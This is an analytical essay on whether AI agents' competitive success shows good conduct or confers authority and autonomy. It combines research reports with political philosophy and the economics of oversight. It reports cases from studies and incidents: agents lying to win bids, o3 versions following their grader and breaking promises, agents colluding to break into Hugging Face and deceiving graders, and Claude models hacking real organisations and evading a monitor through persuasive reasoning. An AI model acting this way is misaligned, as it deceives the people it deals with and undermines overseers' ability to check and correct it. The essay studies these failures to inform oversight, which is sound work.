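In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six larger models bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder knew its own real abilities and costs, but the client saw only what the bidders said. After a contest, an agent could review what had happened and rewrite its own instructions. When the rules allowed deception, this revision raised one Qwen model's win rate from 12 to 56 per cent, and the model also lied more. Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy",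 which is too strong, since they limited the process to one revision. Competition can't explain all the lying, because every model made at least one false claim in 84 per cent or more of its single-bid sessions, before any revision and without permission to deceive.

Rewarding results doesn't always make conduct worse. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no statistically clear change in behaviour after 50 steps of reinforcement learning, and finds that training for honesty made a model lie less often. But *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), which reviews research on AI agents in marketplaces, says studies have repeatedly found that the agents behave worse once honesty conflicts with payoff.

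### Honest while honesty is on the exam

Making honesty part of the contest, as Wei and colleagues did with their penalty, will not screen out an agent that only seeks its grader's approval, because that agent will pass an honesty test too.

Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more with their grader. They measured this by changing what each version believed about its grader. They trained each version further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, because a capable model that was told the grader's preference in the prompt might suspect a test and behave accordingly. One copy of the model read that OpenAI's automated grader rewards single quotation marks in computer code while the company's leaders prefer double ones. A second copy read the reverse. If each copy then writes code with the marks its grader rewards,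 the model is following the grader.

The grader and the leaders had to have opposing preferences. When Højmark and colleagues gave the models only one party's preference in early trials, the models inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that learned that the grader liked double quotation marks might then use them to please the user.

They applied the method to four stages of o3's training, making 36 retrained copies at each stage. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to follow the grader rather than users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law grew from the early to the late stages. When those other parties conflicted with one another, the results changed comparatively little across stages. The trend was clear in two of the four tests they examined most closely and mixed in the other two.

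Quotation marks are harmless, so another test used a case that was not harmless. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and it then turned out that the model couldn't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finished tasks | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
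| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In the right-hand column, the late version is the more honest of the two. A company that announced an honesty test and picked the winner would therefore choose the version that breaks its promises more than twice as often when it thinks only results count. The late version also broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any invented documents, which suggests that it normally acted as though finishing tasks was what counted.

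A second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed, showed a similar pattern. But these versions of o3 had no safety training, and OpenAI didn't release them. The study shows that success in a conduct test can be misleading, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with products on sale.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI agents taking security tests got into computer systems unrelated to the tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the July attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Each agent had to break into a practice program using one specified weakness. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of these programs can't be broken into that way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

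OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to find clues about how the test was scored. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside the rules and unethical.

The agents didn't need the clues. They had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, and OpenAI's scoring would have given them full marks for handing those answers in. They held back from doing so because they wrongly believed that a grader would read their working, and this belief led them to go to elaborate lengths to deceive the grader.

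*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, describes four cases involving the company's own models. The models were looking for a hidden piece of information in what they had been told was a simulation with no internet access. Because of a mistake in the set-up, they did have access, and they broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic found two problems. The models interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue, which it calls biased reasoning, and they were willing to do harm to finish, which it calls recklessness.

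The four cases differ considerably. Claude Mythos 5 kept calling its surroundings a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real. When researchers reran the episode with clearer evidence, it still went ahead, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. In reruns it acted against the target about 69 per cent of the time. A notice forbidding access reduced that to about 23 per cent, and a direct instruction from the operator to zero. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command for giving up didn't work.

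These incidents show that agents can work at a task for many hours and treat the limits on it as one more obstacle. The persistence that helps an agent find an unexpected solution to a hard problem can also help it find a way out of a test. But the incidents don't show that more capable agents behave worse. A weak agent can't break into Hugging Face even if it disregards the rules, so a list of break-ins will contain only capable agents.

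To calculate a rate of misconduct, we would also need to know how many agents had the same opportunity and declined it. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in those tests, but Wijk and colleagues studied mainly the ones that had used the message board. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, so even 700 attackers are weak evidence of how conduct varies between models. Anthropic gave a similar warning about its first three incidents in July, which it called isolated and "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison" in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*.

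### Do abler models behave worse?

Anthropic later came closer to such a comparison by running eight of its models through simulated versions of the incidents. In one scenario, the only solution to a hacking exercise lay outside the permitted area, and the researchers counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In another, the model could not complete ordinary programming tasks without testing or crossing the boundary of its working environment.

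| Claude model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Tried to cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic considers Mythos 5.1 the most capable of the eight models, but it didn't consistently behave worse than the others. It never tried to cross the boundary, which was the best result, though five less capable models did better in the hacking exercise. Sonnet 4.6 behaved fairly well in the hacking exercise but worst of all at the boundary. Good conduct in one situation doesn't guarantee it in another, so a single score for "behaving well" would hide these differences.

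Mythos 5.1 also did much better than its predecessor, Mythos 5, in both scenarios. In a further test of 11 models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 showed the least biased reasoning. Training for this particular test probably didn't cause the improvement, because Anthropic had not been tracking the problem closely until it investigated the incidents. Anthropic suspects that better training tasks and more training in good conduct were responsible. So a developer can make a model both more capable and better behaved, at least by these measures.

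Anthropic wrote the tests, sells the models and advises caution about the exact ranking. An automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. The newer models did severe harm in the hacking exercise only after correctly concluding that the situation was fake. That makes their behaviour less worrying, unless they would reach the same convenient conclusion about a real situation, as Mythos 5 did.

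The same report includes a more direct test of the effect of training. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight models carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in settings that encourage cheating did attack, in 38 per cent of runs. Since this version started out as the same model, the most likely cause of the difference is what its training rewarded.

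### It depends on who is checking

The case for expecting winners to behave well is strongest where misconduct loses business. A company whose agent lies to suppliers may lose them, and it will then replace the agent. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive commercial practices, so a sales agent that makes up the claim that a watch case is silicone can get its owner into legal trouble. Developers also select for conduct. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election material, OpenAI's system blocked the job, although it allowed their sales and social media training.

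All of these pressures require somebody to notice the misconduct and penalise it. Suppose each false claim earns a sales agent's owner £10, but the owner must pay £100 in compensation to any customer who discovers one. If customers discover one false claim in 20, compensation averages £5 per false claim and lying is profitable. If they discover one in five, it averages £20 and honest agents make more money. Whether higher profit is a sign of honesty or dishonesty therefore depends on how often customers discover false claims, even if the agents in the two markets are identical.

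A more capable agent may be able to tell which customers will check what it says. If it lies only to the others, it can profit from both groups, and more checking by the same customers won't help. A capable agent can also be good at explaining itself. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated so persuasively that one of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of its actions. When researchers showed the monitor the actions without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

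Good conduct in one set of tests also doesn't guarantee good conduct elsewhere. Opus 5 was among the better-behaved models in Anthropic's tests. But Wei and colleagues cite a simulation in which Opus 5 ran a vending-machine business and used dishonest tactics to get lower prices from its suppliers. Andon Labs, which runs the simulation, titled its report "once again the best capitalist, once again misaligned".

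Winning is evidence of good conduct to the extent that a contest rewards good conduct and can detect bad conduct, including when the agent thinks nobody is looking. The trial that Agent 7 won did neither, because it counted only correct invoices per hour and nobody asked the suppliers what Agent 7 had told them.

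## Does superior ability give a system a right to decide?

Suppose Agent 7 passes every further test the company sets. It handles invoices better than anyone on the staff, catches the forgeries, and tells suppliers the truth even when no one is watching. It also means well, in whatever sense an AI system can. Someone then proposes that Agent 7 decide what staff and suppliers must do about payments, because no person at the company would decide as well.

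That is a good reason to use Agent 7, but the proposal would also give it authority over them. As the philosopher Daniel Viehoff explains in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014), people under an authority have a duty to follow its decision because the authority made it, even if the decision is mistaken. If a government has authority over taxes, a citizen who correctly believes the rate is too high still has a duty to pay.

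### "What makes you boss?"

The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing best doesn't give someone a right to rule, and he calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound, he compared it to reasoning "I'm right about what the law should be. Therefore I should rule." He replies to anyone who argues this way, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

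Like the finance manager's argument, this one lacks a bridge premise. The simplest candidate is that whoever knows best what should be done may make laws and enforce them. Estlund finds this implausible because it would make Catholics' right to rule depend only on whether Catholicism was true, and if Catholics were powerful enough, they could decide that for themselves. He thinks the premise is no more plausible for economists, and it is hard to see why it would be more plausible for AI systems.

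Even in medicine, where sensible people do what their doctors tell them, superior ability does not by itself give someone the right to decide. Estlund (2009) points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that a doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent. A surgeon who correctly believes that a stranger needs an operation may not force him into the hospital.

Estlund's premise is that expertise justifies political authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. The view that one's own race should rule doesn't qualify, so objections to a law based on it have no weight. But a view can qualify even if it is false, so atheists may object to laws that rest only on Catholic doctrine, even if the doctrine is true. Estlund suspects that no claim that one group knows better than another would pass this test. Educated people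 may know more economics, for instance, but they may also share some bias that nobody has thought to measure. Someone could reasonably worry about this even if no such bias exists. Someone could also reasonably worry that an AI system picked up a bias in training that its developers haven't noticed, even if it didn't.

Even if nobody may rule because they know best, Estlund thinks ability still matters, because we want decisions to be good as well as fair. Governing by coin toss would be perfectly fair, but he thinks it would be absurd. His model is the jury. A jailer has a duty to release a defendant whom the jury acquits, even if the jury got it wrong, but only because trials do much better than chance at sorting the guilty from the innocent. On his view, authority belongs to the procedure that makes the best decisions, chosen from the procedures that are acceptable to all qualified points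 of view. So an AI system could make better laws than any parliament and still lack the authority that a mediocre parliament has.

Caplan found this hard to believe. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, published in Cato Unbound, he wrote that "because I know best" seems a far better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's argument was circular. If "reasonable" just means "popular", Estlund has defended democracy by assuming that popular views are the ones that count. If it means something else, many of the public's views may not be reasonable, since Caplan considers the average American's economic views "at least moderately crazy and vicious". He asked how wrong a majority could be before Estlund would call it too unreasonable to be the boss.

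Estlund can avoid the circle, because he would disqualify a racist view however many people held it. But he then has to say which views qualify, and he admits that this needs more work. Without an answer, we can't tell how to treat people who reject a medical AI system after it has outperformed every doctor for twenty years. They might be like atheists under Catholic law, or cranks whose objection we can ignore. Caplan's criticism is fair, but even if the public's views are too unreasonable to count, it doesn't follow that economists may rule.

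### Juries that nobody should obey

The philosopher Jason Brennan accepts that expertise doesn't entitle anyone to power. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes him agreeing that a nutritionist may not force people to follow a diet, even one that would be good for them. He argues instead that when citizens are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics, this justifies refusing them authority over others.

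Practical Ethics' *Who Should be Allowed to Vote?* explains the idea with three juries whose verdicts should not stand. One ignores the trial, another relies on a bizarre conspiracy theory, and the third convicts the defendant because she is Romanian. Brennan's competence principle extends this to other powerful bodies. He argues that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, if the body that decides is incompetent or morally unreasonable, or decides in an incompetent and morally unreasonable way.

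The competence principle sets a minimum standard, which people can meet without being the best available. Suppose a tribunal refuses 6 per cent of valid claims for disability benefits, and an AI system would refuse 2 per cent. The AI system's lower error rate doesn't make the tribunal incompetent.

Better AI could still raise that minimum. If the tribunal could easily use the system to check its refusals, and knew that this would catch most of the mistakes, deciding without it might be incompetent. A doctor who never orders a routine blood test is open to a similar complaint. Claimants could then reasonably demand that the tribunal consult the system, which is a much smaller change than letting the system decide.

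If the tribunal refused claims at random, its decisions would violate the principle, but the principle doesn't determine who should replace it. When a judge dismisses a bad jury, the court swears in another one rather than taking a verdict from the cleverest person in the public gallery. A government could retrain the tribunal, appoint new members, or pass a law that lets an AI system decide subject to appeal. The case for that law would be strong if somebody had to do the job and no group of people could do it competently. But the system's right to decide would come from the law, and the system would also have to pass Brennan's test. A system that is right 98 per cent of the time but refuses some claimants because they are Romanian has the same fault as the third jury.

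### Equals who set knowledge aside

Viehoff offers a reason against rule by experts that applies even when everyone agrees who the expert is. He imagines a couple who want a Christian marriage. One is a church deacon and knows far more about what that involves, so they would come closer to their ideal if she made all the important decisions. But unless her spouse had the final say on other matters of similar importance, they would no longer be equals. A couple who value equality may share the decisions, even if some decisions turn out worse.

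Viehoff thinks fellow citizens are in a similar position. They disagree about matters such as tax and property but need common rules. If they all obey the result of a vote, they can settle on rules without letting the rich or the strong impose their own. He accepts that a good enough outcome can outweigh equality, although people would then have reason to regret losing it.

This argument is weaker against AI than it first appears. Viehoff says people can remain equals while submitting to an impartial arbitrator, because the arbitrator isn't part of their relationship. An AI system that belonged to nobody and favoured nobody might be a very good arbitrator. Viehoff adds that people value governing themselves, which could explain why they would rather vote, but that reason is separate from equality.

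Real AI systems, however, have owners. Agent 7 can't be an impartial judge between the company and its suppliers, because the company chose it and can replace it after an unwelcome ruling. If one AI developer supplied the arbitrator for a whole country, its staff would have great power over their fellow citizens, which Viehoff argues against. The comparison with marriage is also open to dispute. *Social Equality and Democratic Authority* argues that an equal say in politics can't be justified by an analogy with valuable personal relationships alone, or by a basic judgment alone that unequal power is objectionable.

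### When obeying helps

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the strongest argument from ability to authority. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he defended what he calls the service conception, on which authorities exist to serve the people they direct. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out the conditions that an authority must meet:

1. People would act more in line with the reasons they already have if they tried to follow its directives than if they didn't. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.
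2. In the matter at hand, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.
3. The authority bases its directives on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to those people.

In *Authority and Expertise* (2016), Viehoff describes a plane passenger who has a heart attack. A doctor on board can't carry out the treatment but can tell another passenger how to do it. The second passenger already has a duty to help, and can best fulfil it by obeying the doctor. Although nobody elected the doctor, the doctor has a decent answer to "What makes you boss?" because the sick passenger may die unless people follow the doctor's instructions.

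An AI agent could be in the doctor's position. Suppose an agent tells a woman with diabetes how much insulin to take, and its doses are right on 90 days out of 100, while her own would be right on 70. If she treats its instructions as advice and overrules them on the 20 days when the dose looks odd, but the agent was wrong on only 5 of those days, she corrects 5 mistakes and makes 15 new ones. The number of days with the right dose falls to 80. She does better by treating the instructions as binding, at least until she can tell which odd doses are mistakes. This is why Raz thinks an authority's directive should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons.

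The second condition limits what the agent may decide. It matters that she chooses her own career, even if she would live longer by giving up her job as a chef, because that choice is part of making a life of one's own. The third condition concerns how the agent reaches its instructions. If it has learned to recommend whatever earns a good grade, or whatever sells more insulin, its instructions aren't based on her reasons and so it has no authority over her, even if its doses have been fine so far.

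A financial agent has more trouble meeting the first condition, because good investment results often come from luck. In a rising market, nearly every agent that buys shares will have a good record. Even a skilful agent would have authority only over how its client pursues a goal. If a man asks it to help him retire at 60, he may have good reason to follow its instructions about which funds to buy. But if he decides to spend the money on his daughter's wedding instead, he hasn't defied any authority. Viehoff's doctor is in a similar position, since knowing how to save a life doesn't require special insight into whether people have a duty to save it.

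Philosophers disagree about whether people must also be able to recognise the authority. Raz wrote that "to exist authorities must be knowable". Kirby argues that this requirement helps Raz explain how people can obey and still rely on their own judgment, but that it conflicts with Raz's view that a government may act on true beliefs about the good life which some citizens reject. The dispute matters little for the woman with diabetes, because she can delete the app.

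Viehoff thinks rule by experts fails at the step of identifying the expert. Suppose a patient would choose the right treatment 60 per cent of the time, a good agent 90 per cent and a bad agent 30 per cent. If the patient can only guess which of the two agents is the good one, obeying the chosen agent also gives the right treatment 60 per cent of the time. The patient benefits from obeying only if they can pick the good agent more often than chance.

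Patients can often check a medical adviser's record without medical training, because they can see who recovers. But people can check an adviser's moral record only against their own considered moral views. People who disagree deeply will therefore trust different advisers, and no single adviser will have authority over all of them. Diabetics of every political party can agree that an agent gets doses right, but they have no similar way to agree that it correctly divides a health budget between children and the elderly. Governments constantly have to make decisions like the one about the budget, so Raz's argument gives a skilled agent some authority over doses but very little over how a country is governed.

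*Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* also argues that the normal justification thesis doesn't capture what makes a democracy legitimate.

### A ruler that nobody can check

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Tony Rost asks what would happen if an AI system with a limited role in government were far more capable than anyone who might check it. Rost uses six tests: whether the system's power is legitimate, whether the system can answer for its conduct, whether people can correct it or shut it down, whether they can contest its decisions, whether it stays within its proper role, and whether other institutions could cope if it failed.

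Rost first applies the tests to existing institutions. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, to inform sentences but not to determine them. That works while judges can still form their own opinion. Central banks have a lot of independence, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. Rost argues that with a vastly superior system the checks would all fail together, because they depend on overseers who can judge how well the system is doing.

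The same problem affects Raz's argument, which Rost considers the most promising route to legitimacy for such a system. People would have to compare the system's results with what would have happened without it. But the system might have changed the economy too much for anyone to do this, and it could influence the statistics that people used to judge it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) raises the related worry that, although citizens normally place conditions on their rulers' authority, few would feel qualified to resist a judgment that everyone considered superintelligent.

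Rost concludes that the imagined system has structural failures on four of the six tests. One objection is that the tests come from democratic theory, which assumes that citizens can follow their rulers' reasons, so a superhuman ruler was bound to fail. Rost replies that the tests give varied results for existing institutions. This shows that the tests can be used to distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superhuman system could have passed. Rost also treats failure on a single test as enough to reject a proposal, but admits that existing institutions don't fully satisfy all six, so the same standard might require abolishing some of them, such as central banks.

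The point about checks failing together is more useful, and it doesn't depend on superintelligence. If the clerk can't tell whether Agent 7 had a good reason to refuse an invoice, neither can the director who relies on the clerk's report, so neither review is an effective check on the agent.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" differently, to mean that people subject to a power believe it has a right to rule. Good performance doesn't guarantee that belief. Social media let far more people publish, but the public still asked why a few companies should set the rules for speech. Abiri recommends that institutions people already recognise make the rules for AI, explain them in familiar ways, and give anyone affected a fair review.

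This is sensible advice for a government that wants people to accept an AI system, but their acceptance doesn't prove that the system has a right to rule. Abiri cites evidence from China that orderly legal procedures made even online censorship seem more legitimate. People might accept an AI system for equally poor reasons, such as the official look of its letters. Estlund asks whether people ought to obey, and a survey of their beliefs can't settle that.

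### Borrowed rights

Ability can help justify a system's role without being the source of its right to decide. Viehoff distinguishes the claim that people must obey experts because of their expertise from the claim that experts should fill offices whose authority has another source. Suppose a constitution creates the post of finance minister and tells the president to appoint the best-qualified person. If the president mistakenly appoints someone incompetent, that person still has the minister's powers, which the country's best economist lacks.

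Delegation works in a similar way, because an agent's permission comes from the person who delegates, not from its own ability. When someone asks an agent to sort the files on their own laptop, the agent exercises the user's right to arrange them and gains no authority over anyone. Estlund's question is easy to answer here, because the user authorized the agent. The remaining worries are practical, such as whether the agent will delete something. But people can't delegate rights they don't have, so if the laptop holds a colleague's only copy of a contract, the user has no right to let an agent delete it.

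Government is at the other extreme, because most citizens never agreed to be governed and can't easily leave. They disagree about what the government should aim at, and the state uses force against those who disobey. All the objections to rule by experts are therefore strongest here, and a government can't avoid them by calling its use of AI a delegation. It can delegate only powers it legitimately has, and it must remain able to judge how the system uses them.

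### People who never agreed

Many uses of AI fall between these extremes. A company uses an agent for its own business, but the agent's decisions affect people who never agreed to its use, as when a lender uses AI to decide who gets a loan or an insurer uses it to set the price of a policy. Lazar (2024) argues in *Automatic Authorities* that a good purpose is not enough to justify power over other people. It also matters whether the right person is using the power and how they use it, including whether those affected can understand and challenge a decision.

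Lazar gives the example of smartphone contact tracing during the Covid-19 pandemic. The apps needed Apple's and Google's cooperation to work properly on most phones, and the companies chose a design that protected privacy but couldn't support manual contact tracing. That may have been the right balance, but Lazar argues that public health authorities should have struck it. The two companies had the skill to build the system and the right to design their own software, but their choice settled a public question for everyone who depended on the system.

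Requiring consent from everyone a decision affects would be too strict. A new bakery doesn't need permission from the bakery it puts out of business. Pedestrians never agreed to share the roads with human drivers either, and rely on public rules about who may drive and how. It is better to ask how easily people can avoid a company's decision. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. The assistant isn't claiming authority over its user, because it doesn't order anyone to be a vegetarian, but the people who wrote its rules might still be using it to coerce others by limiting what they can do. The user would be coerced if the assistant were the only practical way to shop, but not if they could switch to another assistant or walk to a butcher.

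Competitive success can make a system's power harder to justify. Suppose five lenders use five different agents, each of which wrongly rejects one good applicant in five. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject only about one good applicant in 3,000. Now suppose all five lenders switch to the agent that performs best. Even if it halves the error rate, one good applicant in ten will be rejected by every lender. The real difference would be smaller, because lenders look at similar information and their mistakes already overlap. But when every lender uses the same agent, applicants it wrongly rejects can't go elsewhere, so they have a stronger claim to an explanation and an appeal.

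Agent 7's suppliers are in a similar position. They agreed to sell to the company, but have no more right to choose its payments agent than they had to choose its clerk. The company can let Agent 7 pay and query bills because it has the right to do those things itself. It can't give Agent 7 the right to settle whether it owes a disputed £3,000, because a court decides that if the two sides can't agree. A large supplier can afford to sue, but a small one that gets most of its income from the company probably can't, so Agent 7's refusal will be final in practice unless someone else at the company is willing to review the invoice. Even if Agent 7 is very accurate, the few suppliers it wrongly refuses will still need that review.

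## How should competitive success count when deciding an agent's autonomy?

A company may let an agent make its own payments for it, but it still has to decide how many of them someone should check. The agent's competitive record is relevant because an agent that succeeds more often earns its owner more. But other numbers matter too, and the decision often depends more on them than on the success rate.

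### Two agents and an approval step

Suppose a freight broker is choosing between two agents that book lorries for its customers. (All the numbers are invented.) The broker earns $10 from each successful booking. Occasionally an agent does something serious that nobody authorised, such as signing a long contract with a haulier, and each of these acts costs the broker $50,000. Agent A succeeds on 98 per cent of bookings and commits a serious unauthorised act once in every 2,000 bookings. Agent B succeeds on 95 per cent and commits a serious unauthorised act once in every 50,000.

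Without supervision, A earns an average of $9.80 per booking but loses $25 to unauthorised acts, so the broker loses $15.20 per booking. B earns $9.50 and loses $1, which leaves $8.50. A's higher success rate earns an extra 30 cents per booking, but its worse conduct costs an extra $24. A contest that counted only successful bookings would still rank A first.

The broker could instead pay an employee to approve each booking. Suppose this costs $1, stops 99 per cent of the serious acts and never blocks a good booking. A's losses from those acts then fall from $25 to 25 cents. The average result per booking is:

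| | Unsupervised | With approval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | −$15.20 | $8.55 |
| Agent B | $8.50 | $8.49 |

The broker does best by using the winner, A, and checking its work. If the broker then drops the checks because A won, it moves from the best of the four arrangements to the worst.

Choosing an agent and choosing its permissions are therefore separate decisions. Requiring approval improves A's result by $23.75 a booking but makes B's a cent worse, so the broker could reasonably let only B act without approval, even though B lost.

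But A's advantage is only five cents, and it depends on approval being cheap and very reliable. If approval cost $1.10, or stopped only 98 per cent of the serious acts, the broker would do better to use B unsupervised. The finance manager could likewise lose the benefit of a better agent by pairing it with an inattentive clerk.

### When to free the winner

Winning a contest over bookings wouldn't justify giving A more autonomy, even if A succeeded every time. Each booking would earn $10 and lose $25, so the broker would lose $15 on each one.

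The best arrangement does depend on the cost of a serious act. If each one cost $500 instead of $50,000, A would earn $9.55 unsupervised and B $9.49. Requiring approval would cost $1 and save about 25 cents, so the broker should use A and let it work alone. With the other numbers unchanged, this is the best arrangement whenever a serious act costs less than $625.

A's conduct could also improve. With the cost back at $50,000, freeing A becomes the best choice if it commits a serious act less often than about once in 49,500 bookings. A's better conduct, not its rank, would then give the broker a good reason to free it.

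### Five levels of autonomy

The table offers only two choices, but there are many arrangements between approving everything and approving nothing. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five, which they name after the part the user plays. Applied to Agent 7, they might look like this:

| Level | User's role | How the company would pay its invoices |
|---|---|---|
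| 1 | Operator | The clerk does the work and asks Agent 7 for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the clerk can take over any of it |
| 3 | Consultant | Agent 7 does the work and asks for the clerk's advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | Agent 7 asks only when it is stuck or a payment needs permission |
| 5 | Observer | Agent 7 does everything, and the clerk can only read the log or switch it off |

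Scales like this are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these five levels, with stricter controls at the higher ones, and traces the levels back to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can safely run alone on a simple task. "More autonomy does not simply mean a better agent", they write. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues links the two more closely, suggesting that agents reach higher levels of autonomy as their capabilities advance. Both views can be right, because greater ability makes a higher level of autonomy possible but doesn't make it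 wise to grant it.

Feng and colleagues propose a test of autonomy that partly undoes this separation. An agent first attempts the tasks alone, and it counts as level 5 if it reaches a set accuracy. If it falls short, the testers gradually add human involvement until it succeeds. If the required accuracy were 97 per cent, A would count as level 5 and B as something lower, although B is the one the broker could leave unsupervised. The test is useful for measuring how much help an agent needs, but an agent that needs no help may still need supervision.

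### Limiting what an agent can do

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent with only a calculator can run unsupervised all day and do very little damage. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who approved it, so a payment the bank can't recall is irreversible even if a clerk signed for it.

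So the broker can also limit what A can do. Suppose 95 per cent of bookings commit the broker to less than $500, and the booking software refuses anything larger unless an employee approves it. A handles the small bookings alone and earns an average of $9.55 on them, because it can lose at most $500. On the rest it earns $8.55 with approval. The overall average of $9.50 is better than any result in the first table. This is a form of level 4, and it lets the broker use the better agent while paying for only a twentieth of the checks.

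The calculation assumes that the limit holds, so the limit has to be in software that A can't alter. It should also apply to running totals, because an agent could otherwise split one $50,000 contract into a hundred $500 ones. Even then, the limit doesn't prevent harm that involves no spending, such as emailing the customer list to a rival.

A level 4 arrangement also needs an attentive approver. Someone who approves 100 of A's bookings a day would see a serious unauthorised act about once in 20 working days, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare. If the employee stops only 90 per cent of these acts, A's result with approval on every booking falls from $8.55 to $6.30. Feng and colleagues call this problem rubber-stamping, and worry that a badly behaved agent could exploit it by gradually persuading a bored user to approve riskier actions. They also point out that an agent that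 needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous may be about as risky as one that needs none. A broker can measure the problem by adding fake bad bookings to the queue and counting how many the employee stops.

### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

Mitchell and colleagues reject full autonomy altogether in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). Feng and colleagues partly agree, accepting that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they allow two possible exceptions. One is an agent in a closed environment, where its actions can't affect the outside world. The other is work so complicated that a person who intervened would introduce errors the agent would have avoided.

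A flat rule against full autonomy is most attractive when nobody knows the agent's rate of serious acts. The broker could work out that B is safe to leave alone only because the example supplied that rate. A real manager has to estimate it, usually while hoping to save the cost of a clerk, and the rule protects everyone else if the estimate is too optimistic. The rule is less convincing for an agent that can lose at most £200 a month from petty cash, because the company knows the largest possible financial loss without knowing anything about the agent.

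Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it, and should stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. Oversight is supposed to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context in which people use it. Doing better than rival systems is not one of these criteria, although a system's accuracy can affect its risks. An agent that only pays a company's invoices would probably fall outside these rules, but its owner could sensibly apply the same standard.

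### How many clean trials?

Before giving A more autonomy, the broker needs evidence that serious acts are rare. If A commits a serious act in 1 in 2,000 trials on average, its chance of completing n independent trials without one is (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 6,000. So if A completes 6,000 representative, independent trials without a serious act, the broker can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 2,000. In general, the number of clean trials needed is about three divided by the rate the broker wants to rule out. If A commits exactly one serious act, the broker needs about 9,500 trials in total for the same confidence.

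Even 6,000 clean trials wouldn't justify giving A more autonomy, because they would only show that its failure rate is below about 1 in 2,000, and at that rate it would lose $15.20 a booking. To show that the rate is below the break-even point of 1 in 49,500, the broker would need about 148,000 clean trials. At 1,000 bookings a week, that would take nearly three years, and the developer would have replaced the agent long before then.

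The broker can collect some of this evidence while it works. If it has an employee approve A's actions at first and records every action the employee stops, each booking provides evidence about A's conduct as well as income. But the experiments on o3 suggest that an agent may behave better when it believes good conduct earns approval.

The trials also have to resemble the job, because measured rates of misconduct can differ greatly between settings. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of security tests in which it believed its models could have reached the internet, and found three cases of a model breaking into a real organisation's systems, or one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found four cases in all, or one in 120 million. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK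 government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five.

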